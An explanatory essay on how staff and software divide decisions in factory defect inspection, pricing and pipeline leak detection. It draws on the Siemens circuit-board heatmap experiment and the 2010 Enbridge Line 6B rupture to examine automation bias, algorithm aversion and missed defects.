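# Who decides when software flags, suggests and ranks: people and algorithms in industrial quality control and pricing

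## How software and staff divide a decision

Manufacturers use software to inspect products, monitor processes, plan supplies and set prices. Most of this software examines a part, a sensor reading or an order and produces an output, which a member of staff then uses, changes or ignores. How well software and staff perform together depends on the software's accuracy, what the person can see, how much time they have, and what happens if nobody acts.

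The software's output is usually a flag, a suggested price or a ranking. A flag signals that something may be faulty or at risk. For example, a camera photographs each circuit board on a line, software measures the solder joints, and a board with an odd-looking joint goes to a side table. A suggested price, such as $4.10 a kilo for steel bar, appears while a salesperson types up a quote. A ranking sorts cases by risk, so that a planner with time for six phone calls can make them about the six orders most likely to go wrong.

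Flags, suggestions and rankings differ in how easily people can check them afterwards. An engineer can cut open a flagged joint and see whether it was sound. Nobody learns whether the steel customer would have paid $4.30, and the planner who calls six customers learns very little about the order ranked 300th.

### From detecting to answering

Even a small decision has several steps. With the circuit board, a person or the software has to notice the odd joint (detecting), then work out whether it is bad or only caught the light, and if it is bad, why (diagnosing). One of them then has to choose whether to scrap, repair or ship the board, and act on that choice, which may only mean dropping the board into a red bin. If the board later fails in a customer's machine, somebody also has to answer for the result.

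Detecting, diagnosing, choosing and acting roughly match a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed to help designers decide what to automate. Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and designers can set each one anywhere from manual to automatic. A factory can therefore fully automate detection and leave the choice entirely to staff. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes the work people do rather than simply removing some of it.

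That model leaves out accountability, and it is hard to see how it could include it, since nobody can dismiss or sue a program. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, requires that the user stay in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. Software should not be able to veto the user's actions unless there is too little time for a person to decide.

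Formal authority alone does not establish much about responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition called *tracing*, which requires that a system's behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. An inspector who has four seconds per board and cannot see the measurement behind the flag would meet neither requirement, whatever the job description says.

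### Four divisions of work

In the simplest arrangement, the software recommends and a person decides. For example, a salesperson sees a suggested price of $4.10 and enters whatever price she thinks is right. If she does nothing, no quote goes out.

Software can also act unless a person overrides it, meaning they replace its output with their own decision. For example, new prices go live at midnight, and a manager who dislikes one has to change it. The manager's screen might look exactly like the salesperson's, but the default, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes, is different. If an overworked person has to approve every price, a backlog builds up, but if they can only override prices, some take effect without anyone having looked at them.

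A third possibility is allocation, where a rule set in advance determines which cases the software settles and which go to a person. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, study a software gate of this kind for circuit boards at Siemens, and the same idea appears in price quoting at a metals supplier. The person, however skilled, has no influence on cases the rule assigns to the software, so whoever writes the rule is in effect deciding thousands of cases at once.

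Finally, under automatic acceptance, the software makes recommendations as if for a person to approve, but a setting puts them into effect without anyone approving each one, provided they stay within a guardrail such as a maximum price change of 3% a week. Software that recommends apartment rents has offered such a setting. Automatic acceptance is similar to allocation, but an allocation rule typically depends on the case, such as the size of the order or the software's confidence, while a guardrail limits the output. Automatic acceptance also makes the records easier to misread, because they may list a human user as having accepted a price that no human read.

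A common scheme, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also uses, puts the human *in* the loop (approving each decision), *on* the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or *over* it (setting objectives and reviewing overall results). For factories, Piller, Nitsch and van der Aalst, in *Hybrid Intelligence in Next Generation Manufacturing*, list five combinations. At one end, a human decides alone and may be slow and biased. At the other, a machine decides alone and goes wrong when its data are incomplete. In between, the machine prepares information for a human decision, the human supplies data for a machine decision, or the two work through the decision together and learn from each other. Piller and his co-authors prefer this last option, though they admit that for a whole production system it is still more vision than reality. Their list is useful for identifying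 who decides, but less useful for understanding what happens when that person is busy.

### Following wrong output, rejecting right output

People can rely on software too much or too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the habit of relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because no alarm went off. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic predictions even when they are right. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several causes, including the feeling that software ignores individual circumstances. One remedy researchers have tried is giving people some control over the output.

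An override rate does not show whether staff are making these errors or using good judgement. If salespeople change 30% of suggested prices, they may be rejecting good advice or correcting bad advice, and it is impossible to tell without knowing which suggestions were right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in a military setting where the researchers knew the right answers. They gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The participants then saw advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds where the advice was said to come from an AI, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and failed to take up right advice 45.1% of the time. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%.

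The 45% figure for aversion looks inflated, so it doesn't show that aversion is five times as common as bias. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice. That makes about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and the public's percentages are based on 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds where the person already agreed with the advice and had nothing to switch. The 9.0% figure for bias is a share of all these rounds, including those with correct advice. In a regression limited to wrong advice, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first seeing advice.

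In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Having to type corrections made people miss more wrong figures but also reject fewer right ones, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the typing and 66% without. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The kind of error made a large difference. People caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

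Software recommendations can change how much evidence people want before calling a part bad, which is separate from how well they can tell good parts from bad ones. In the experiment behind *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants working without recommendations kept a cautious threshold, and recommendations lowered it. Experts told the cases apart better than novices did, but their threshold moved just as much. A firm that measures only overall performance could miss this shift.

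### Watching for rare failures

A more basic difficulty is that people struggle to keep checking software that is nearly always right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and flight decks, and her argument applies to inspection lines with little change. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source where very little happens. Monitoring for rare faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but that leaves the question of who notices when the alarm has stopped working. Bainbridge observed that making the operator write readings in a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

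Bainbridge also questioned whether the operator is competent to check the software. The firm installed it because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the software weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot retrace its steps and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement is a poor check if the firm bought the software because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator's skill also fades from lack of use, so the person who must take over in an emergency may be out of practice when the process is behaving strangely. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

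*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not cure it. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a trial of an inspection cell on a working assembly line, which cut the time per check from 82 to 61 seconds. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often. The developers interpret this as a lighter visual workload, and they may well be right, but the same drop would also appear if operators had stopped checking the component and were reading the answer off the screen. Adding some known defects to the line would help distinguish between these explanations.

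As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. It also proposes that employers drop output targets that penalize people for looking carefully.

### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. Its software detects 95% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the good parts. It therefore flags 95 defective parts and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. A person who checks only the flagged parts can clear the false alarms but can't catch the 5 defects the software missed.

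The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of defective items that the software flags, here 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 out of 293, or 32%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good items passed, so (95% + 98%) / 2 = 96.5%. Ordinary accuracy is a bad guide when defects are rare. Software that never flagged anything would judge 99% of these parts correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

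A precision of 32% does not mean that the software is poor. Computer-security teams know the effect as the base-rate fallacy, which the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still counts as a primary cause of alert fatigue: when real attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) works through the factory version. If π is the share of defective items, R the detection rate and F the share of good items wrongly flagged, then the share of all items that goes on to a second look is

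p = πR + (1 − π)F

For the 10,000 parts, the flagged share is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0293, which gives the same 293 flags. The fabric system's first stage sent on more than half of its images, and 85% of those were false alarms. Lowering the cloth's defect rate from 8% to 1% would have reduced the share sent on only from 53.4% to 49.9%.

Now add an inspector who sees only the flagged parts. She confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 95% of the false ones. On average the results look like this:

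| | Software alone | Software, then inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 95 | 85.5 |
| Defects missed | 5 | 14.5 |
| Good parts scrapped | 198 | 9.9 |
| Precision | 32% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The inspector cuts the number of wrongly scrapped parts from 198 to about 10, but defects caught also fall, from 95 to about 86, and the number of misses nearly triples. She saves about 20 good parts for each extra defect she lets through. Leaving her wages aside, she is worth having if an escaped defect costs less than 20 scrapped parts. That may be true of a plastic lid, but it is surely false of a brake component. Precision improves in both cases, so a manager who looked only at precision would miss the difference.

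Testing the software on its own would not have revealed the lost catches either. Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2022) make the same argument in *A Modeling Approach for Measuring the Performance of a Human-AI Collaborative Process*. They simulated a company that uses machine learning to improve its forecasts, and problems appeared only when they modelled the human and software decisions together.

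The inspector can catch only defects that the software flags. The software flags 95 of every 100 defects and she confirms 90% of those, so the combined detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A perfect inspector would catch 95, because she would not see the other 5.

Further checks of the same kind have the same limit. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) uses data from a circuit-board line where an optical machine flags solder points, an operator judges each flagged one, and a second operator examines the rejects under a microscope. The second operator found that nearly 20% of the rejected components were good. This check saves many components, but a bad joint that the optical machine had passed would never reach the microscope. Research funders face the same asymmetry when software screens grant applications, so *Recall,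 Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) treats recall as the main measure for a first screen. A weak proposal that gets through takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a good one that the software excludes is not considered again.

To find the 5 missing defects, somebody would have to search the 9,707 unflagged parts, of which about one in 1,900 is bad. If the inspector checked them all with her usual error rates, she would find 4 or 5 defects and wrongly reject about 485 good parts. Even that is optimistic, given what Bainbridge reported about attention after the first half hour. Checking a random sample of 200 unflagged parts would take less work, but the sample would contain a defect only about one time in ten. Over many batches, though, such samples would let the factory estimate how many defects its software misses, which it cannot do from the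 flagged parts alone.

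## Defect inspection at a Siemens electronics factory

The error rates in the example of the 10,000 parts were invented. In the summer of 2021, researchers measured real ones at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers used software to help check photographs of circuit boards. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compares workers who could see which part of a board the software flagged with workers who saw only the software's score.

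The researchers recruited all 56 people available on one shift, including production workers, quality engineers and team leaders. All of them knew the boards and had experience of quality control. Each person approved or rejected the same 200 boards from photographs shown in random order. Of these boards, 28 had a defect, such as a missing component or one mounted the wrong way round. Each photograph appeared next to a picture of a faultless board, as is normal at Siemens, and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

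A random half of the workers also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that marks the suspected defect. Everyone had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and their rules for excluding people in advance. Under those rules, they excluded eight people: six who ran out of time, one who approved every board, and one who did far worse than the rest of the group. The remaining 22 workers who saw only the score and 26 who also saw the heatmap made 9,600 judgements in total.

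### From photograph to score and heatmap

The software learned only from photographs of good boards, 50 for each of four board types. It measures how much a new photograph differs from these and treats a large difference as a sign of a defect. This method, called anomaly detection, suits factories because good boards are plentiful and nobody has to list in advance all the ways a board can go wrong. The disadvantage is that the software can also mistake a speck of dust or a change in the light for a defect.

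Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel would work badly, since it gives every pixel equal weight. As Senoner and colleagues explain in their supplement, the software uses the structural similarity index, a standard measure in computer vision. The index compares small patches of two images for brightness, contrast and pattern. In its usual form, the similarity of two matching patches x and y is

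SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical patches score 1. If a capacitor is missing, the pattern in that patch no longer matches the good boards and the index drops there. Averaging over all the patches gives one figure for the photograph, which the software stretches to a scale of 0 to 100 and rounds to a whole number.

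The heatmap shows how much each pixel differs from the good boards. Large differences appear in yellow, orange or red and small ones in blue, and the photograph remains visible underneath.

Senoner and colleagues write that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's point of view, because the score is the same with or without it. But the heatmap does show workers where to look. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether it helped because workers understood the score better or because it pointed at the right component, which a plain arrow might have done equally well.

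### Worse than the software they were checking

By flagging every board that scored below 90, the software alone caught 26 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 good ones, for a detection rate of 92.9% and a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the score averaged a detection rate of 82.0% and a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. Siemens would have caught more defects and scrapped fewer good boards by relying on the cutoff instead of these workers.

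Workers with the heatmap averaged a detection rate of 93.0% and a balanced accuracy of 96.3%. Their balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Nineteen of the 26 did better than the software alone.

The paper does not list the share of good boards that workers passed, but it follows from the definition of balanced accuracy:

share of good boards passed = 2 × balanced accuracy − detection rate

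For the workers with only the score, this gives 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2%. The table applies the rates to 10,000 boards, 1% of them defective, as in the earlier example.

| | Software alone | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Good boards passed | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Defects missed per 10,000 boards | 7 | 18 | 7 |
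| Good boards rejected per 10,000 boards | 173 | 475 | about 40 |

Because the published averages are rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from about 25 to 55. Even so, the heatmap's advantage over the software alone comes entirely from the good boards it saves.

The heatmap did not slow people down. The typical decision took 4.88 seconds with it and 5.01 without, not a significant difference. But these times leave out the six people who failed to finish, five of whom had only the score. Perhaps the heatmap helped the slowest workers most, but six people are too few to say. When the researchers put all eight excluded workers back in, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the main result does not depend on the exclusions. The gain in detection is a little less certain, because under one of the other combinations of exclusion rules it fell to 8.6 points and was no longer statistically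 significant.

### Mostly a problem of distrust

The workers with only the score followed 93.5% of the software's correct outputs and overruled 86.4% of its wrong ones. Workers with the heatmap followed 98.6% and overruled 96.9%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in overruling wrong outputs rests on much less evidence, because the software was wrong about only five boards. The 22 workers with only the score made 110 judgements on those boards and accepted the wrong output 15 times. The heatmap group did so 4 times in 130 judgements.

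The software was right about the other 195 boards. The average worker with only the score overruled it on about 13 of them, compared with about 3 for the average worker with the heatmap. The heatmap prevented between 10 and 11 errors per worker overall, and about 10 of these were cases of overruling the software when it was right. At this factory, the heatmap therefore mainly corrected too little reliance on the software. That makes sense, because a score of 84 gives a worker nothing specific to check, so she looks over the whole board, finds nothing wrong in five seconds, and approves it.

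The missed defects fit this explanation. The 22 workers with only the score let through about 111 defective boards in total. The software had missed at most 15 of these, so the workers approved at least 96 boards despite a score below 90. They overrode about one in six of the correct flags they saw, compared with about one in 14 in the heatmap group.

The heatmap group and the software therefore missed different boards, although their detection rates are almost identical. The software missed two defective boards, which the heatmap workers caught at least 92% of the time. They could catch them because they judged every board, whereas the inspector in the earlier example saw only flagged parts. The heatmap may also have helped, since a small defect can leave a bright spot without changing the score for the whole board very much. But each of these workers let through about two defective boards,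 nearly all of which the software had flagged.

Siemens could use this by holding back any board that either the worker or the software rejects. If the heatmap workers had made the same judgments under this rule, it would have missed at most 4 of 728 defects. Per 10,000 boards, as in the table, that is at most one missed defect instead of seven, but up to 170 more good boards held back. Workers might not make the same judgments, though, because a worker who cannot clear a flag has less reason to examine it.

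The heatmap also changed workers' opinions of the software. Both groups saw the same scores from the software, then rated how it had performed compared with their expectations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.0 among workers who saw only the scores and 6.1 among those who also saw the heatmap.

### When one board in a hundred is defective

In the experiment, 14% of the boards were defective. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than workers normally see, but argue that it probably mattered little because both groups saw the same boards. That argument supports the comparison between the two groups, but not the number of misses per 10,000 boards or the comparison between people and software. People's error rates may change when defects are rarer, while the software's stay the same because it scores each photograph separately.

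At five seconds a board, workers in the experiment came to a defective board about every 36 seconds and finished in around 17 minutes. If 1% of boards were defective, they would come to one about every eight minutes, and 10,000 boards would take 14 hours. That job would be much closer to the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for more than half an hour. People who have come to expect good boards would probably approve them more readily, so they would miss more defects than the table shows and reject fewer good boards.

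In the experiment, 26 of the software's 29 flags were correct, a precision of 90%. If only 1% of items were defective, its precision would fall to about 35%, and about two in three flags would be false alarms. Workers who saw only the score dismissed many correct flags even when nearly all flags were correct, and they seem unlikely to dismiss fewer after a month of false alarms. A heatmap might be more useful in these conditions because it lets workers quickly see that a bright spot is only dust, but the experiment did not test this.

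### How far the result reaches

The researchers did not include a group of Siemens workers without software because they wanted to keep the other two groups large enough. We therefore don't know whether the bare score improved or worsened the performance of the workers who saw it, only that they did worse than the score would have done by itself.

An online version of the test in July 2021 did include such a group. The researchers recruited 430 participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants were not inspectors, but they could compare each board with the reference picture.

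| Online participants | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and heatmap | 87.6% | 77.7% |

The score alone clearly helped participants, and the heatmap helped them further, but even the best group fell well short of the software's 95.6%. Participants overruled 79.1% of the software's wrong outputs with the heatmap and 65.8% without it, but they lost more than they gained because they also overruled it when it was right. The results exclude about half of the 861 people who started, because they dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or broke another rule. Those who remained were probably more careful than the average recruit.

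The factory result comes from one site, one shift and four types of board. The workers judged photographs, so they could not tilt a board to see whether a bright mark was a scratch or a reflection. Sessions lasted at most 35 minutes, which gives little evidence of how people would use a heatmap in their third month, when the novelty has gone and they may have stopped looking at the blue areas. Siemens has funded one of the authors, and at least one has since moved to EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells software to manufacturers. These limitations do not make the difference between the groups less real, but a factory manager should treat the 7.7 points as a reason to run a trial rather than as a forecast.

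The evidence that workers with a heatmap beat the software is weaker than the evidence that they beat workers without one. The software's detection rate was calculated from 28 defective boards. If it had caught one more, its balanced accuracy would have been 97.3%, above the heatmap group's average.

Research on people working with AI gives another reason for caution. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers found this pattern in an earlier analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI that are closer to the Siemens software. The gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI's output came with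 explanations, but the studies differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect.

### Highlights in the wrong place

A heatmap helps when it marks the right component, but can be worse than none when it marks the wrong one. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports evidence of this harm from a simulated chocolate factory. In the first experiment, 30 participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each mould, they saw a message stating whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes by hand so that they could control each kind of error.

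Overall, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. In one trial out of ten, however, the message correctly reported a fault but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the real fault. In these trials, people made more errors with the box than without it. Eye-tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

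Müller and her co-authors note that studies of mammograms, luggage X-rays and military surveillance had found similar effects. They also point out that highlights help most when they are reliable and the task is difficult, but that these are also the conditions in which people stop searching on their own. The Siemens heatmap was good enough that this problem hardly showed, though the evidence comes from only five wrong outputs. In a parallel experiment with American radiologists, Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, but that doctors who saw them overruled 50.8% of wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for doctors who did not.

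Experiments from 2025 are less favourable to explanations than the Siemens one. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, a conference abstract from that year, Müller and Knoll again used chocolate bars, but asked participants whether a flawed bar was still good enough to keep, a question with no right answer. Heatmaps had no overall effect, though they made people discard more bars when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small but eye-catching. This happened only when participants relied on the heatmap without opening the original image. At Siemens the photograph showed through the colours, which may have made it harder to rely on the heatmap alone.

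*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance*, also from 2025, examines a similar accept-or-reject task in surgery. Participants judged whether software had correctly aligned an X-ray image with a three-dimensional scan. They were about 55% accurate without AI, 71% with it and 68% with AI and explanations. They rated the explained version higher for trust and helpfulness, although they did slightly worse with it and often failed to notice when the AI was wrong.

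In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep specialists used AI with explanations to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. They typically identified individual events no better than the AI alone, and at least one accepted its false alarms. When they used the AI to check their work, however, they often did better than the AI on the total counts that matter for a diagnosis.

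These results make it risky to judge an explanation by how people feel about it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) takes a circuit-board heatmap like the Siemens ones and adds text written by an AI model. The text explains that the colours show where the anomaly is but not why it occurred. The paper measures perceived understanding and perceived trust, but a rise in either would not show whether a factory's inspectors catch more defects.

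A heatmap can also mislead if it does not reflect how the software reached its output. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers on industrial inspection show only that the heatmap highlights a plausible region, without testing whether those pixels affected the result. This is less of a worry at Siemens, where both the score and the heatmap measure departures from good boards. It matters more for neural networks, where a separate method usually produces the heatmap afterwards.

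### On working assembly lines

Factory reports from 2025 and 2026 cover speed and flags in more detail than what people and software miss together. *Automating quality control through an expert system* (Scarton, Formentini and Romano, 2025) describes a project at a small Italian firm that assembles gearboxes for robots by pressing components together. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2022. Its software checks each pressing step and identifies the component responsible for a fault, which gives the worker something specific to examine, as a heatmap does. Defect identification rose from 6% at the end of the line to 15% with the step-by-step checks. This increase is valuable if the additional flags are right, but if many are false alarms, somebody has to spend time clearing them.

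The Turkish cooker-hood factory in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, where operators looked at the product 82% less often, used a system more like the Siemens heatmap. A robot arm moved a camera over the hood, the software marked suspected defects on the operator's screen, and an alert sounded. The operator decided whether to accept or reject the hood. The software was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit symbols on the control buttons for surface damage.

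The developers considered 85% acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks every flagged area. But to find a scratch the software missed, an operator would have to look at the rest of the hood, and the new system cut the station's operators from three to one. Several operators said they felt less engaged in the work and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. The developers measured the software's accuracy and the operators' workload, but they don't report how many defects the software and the operators both missed.

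## Leak alarms dismissed in an oil pipeline control room

In the Siemens experiment, each worker who overruled a correct flag did so alone. In a control room, several people may share the decision to dismiss a flag, and each may believe that someone else has checked it. Staff at Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, dismissed leak alarms in this way after its Line 6B ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. They restarted the pumps twice and learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when a gas company employee phoned to say that oil was getting into a creek.

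This case comes from an oil pipeline rather than a factory, and the software was a hydraulic model, an older kind than programs that learn from examples. The case is useful because it led to a public investigation, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board interviewed the staff and studied transcripts of their calls. Its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), shows who saw the alarms and what they did about them. It puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and by mid-2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

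### How a leak can look like a bubble

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and staff in Edmonton, Alberta, ran it remotely. The leak-detection software, called the Material Balance System, modelled the line's pipes, valves, pumps and hills. It used live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate how much oil should be moving through each section, then compared the result with the flow meters. The basic arithmetic of such a system is

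missing oil = oil in − oil out − increase in oil held in the pipe

If too much oil was missing, an alarm sounded in the control room. Its label indicated the size of the suspected leak. A "5-minute" alarm meant the largest leak, a "20-minute" alarm a smaller one and a "2-hour" alarm the smallest.

The calculation assumes that liquid fills the pipe. Where the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a bubble, a condition engineers call column separation. It is usually harmless, and operators can close the bubble by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. But while the bubble fills, more oil enters the line than leaves it, as in a leak.

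A rupture also leaves a void in the pipe, so the software can show column separation when the line is leaking. Enbridge's procedures treated the software as unreliable whenever column separation was present. A large leak could therefore lead staff to discount the leak alarm, and the usual remedy for column separation, pumping in more oil, would push more oil out through the hole.

Staff had some reason to expect a false alarm, since most flags can be false when real faults are rare. The control room's leak-detection analysts took an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per shift about alarms in 2010, and one of them told investigators that column separation typically explained three calls in five. But on Line 6B, the alarm records showed only three cases of column separation, all since October 2009 and none near Marshall. Column separation is most common on high ground, and the land near Marshall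 is fairly flat. The staff judged the alarm by their experience of the whole network, but the records for this line would have made them more suspicious.

### Who could diagnose and who could stop

The operator at the console could stop the line for any safety reason. When a leak alarm sounded, he told a shift lead, who nearly always passed the alarm to the analyst. Enbridge had created the analyst's job only in 2008, and it belonged to the information technology department.

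| | Job under Enbridge's procedures | Relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Run the line, and stop it if in doubt | The analyst, to judge the leak alarm |
| Shift lead | Support operators, alert field staff | The analyst, for the technical explanation |
| Analyst | Check whether the software was working properly | The operator, to read the pressures and decide if there was a leak |
| On-call supervisor | Approve or refuse a restart after an unresolved problem | The analyst's explanation |

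Control room staff expected the analyst to call each alarm "valid" or "false", but the analysts' flowchart used neither word. If the software showed vapour in the line, analysts following the flowchart had to report that the software was unreliable and that the operator should decide whether to start the line.

An unreliable alarm does not rule out a leak, so the operator still has to check other evidence, whereas a false alarm means there is no leak. Enbridge's procedures also let staff restart the line without further approval after a false alarm, but not after a valid one.

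A separate rule required staff to stop the line and have field workers check for a leak if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes, whether or not their diagnosis was right. Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its control room had also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. One operator told investigators that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding the limit.

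### From rupture to discovery

On Sunday, July 25, the day operator was stopping Line 6B for a planned ten-hour pause. At 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of the shutdown, the pipe split open just downstream of the Marshall pumping station. Three alarms appeared on his screen almost at once: an invalid pressure, low pressure at the station's intake, and a notice that the station had shut itself down. By 6:03 he also had a 5-minute leak alarm and seven more pressure alarms.

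He told a shift lead, who contacted the analyst. At 6:05 the analyst, who had been in the job for 18 months and had no earlier experience of pipeline operations, told the operator that column separation had caused the leak alarm. The alarm cleared within minutes. Leak alarms normally cleared after a shutdown because the oil had stopped moving, but the operator and his mentor, who each had about 30 years' experience, stopped worrying about the low pressure. Under Enbridge's procedures, the pressure drop, the station's shutdown and the leak alarm together required emergency calls to the field, but nobody made them.

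The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30. Enbridge required no written handover, and neither the incoming operator nor one of the incoming shift leads heard about the leak alarm. At 9:25 a resident called 911 about a strong smell near Marshall's airport. Firefighters searched for a gas leak, found nothing and left.

At 4:04 a.m. on Monday, the night operator restarted the line. By 4:12 he had a 5-minute leak alarm. The night analyst, a former operator with 20 years' experience, attributed it to column separation. The analyst then realized that nobody had adjusted the software for closed valves at another pumping station, which gave him another reason to doubt the alarm. By 4:24 the operator had received two more leak alarms and still had almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The ten-minute rule required him to stop, but a shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping.

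The other shift lead was using a draft procedure that Enbridge had not approved. It let staff estimate how long the line would take to fill, which he put at 20 minutes, and begin counting the ten minutes only after that. Meanwhile, the night operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking. The colleague replied "either way it'll be fun", according to transcripts published by The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site.

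At about 5:00 the operator reported that oil was entering the pipeline at around 396,000 gallons an hour. Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons since the restart. If the flow was steady, that was less than a fifth of what he had pumped. Under another Enbridge procedure, a gap of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak. The shift lead had him stop the line at 5:03, but nobody declared a leak.

At 6:35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a leak, or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarm was false and the missing oil was filling a severe column separation. An hour of pumping had failed to restore the pressure, which should have made this explanation less convincing, but the analyst took it to mean that the bubble was bigger than they had thought. The supervisor approved another attempt.

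The pumps ran again from 7:20 to 7:52, and there were many more alarms and hardly any pressure beyond Marshall. Just before going off shift, the night operator told the Sarnia operator, "Something about this feels wrong." The Sarnia operator later told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst that morning about a possible leak.

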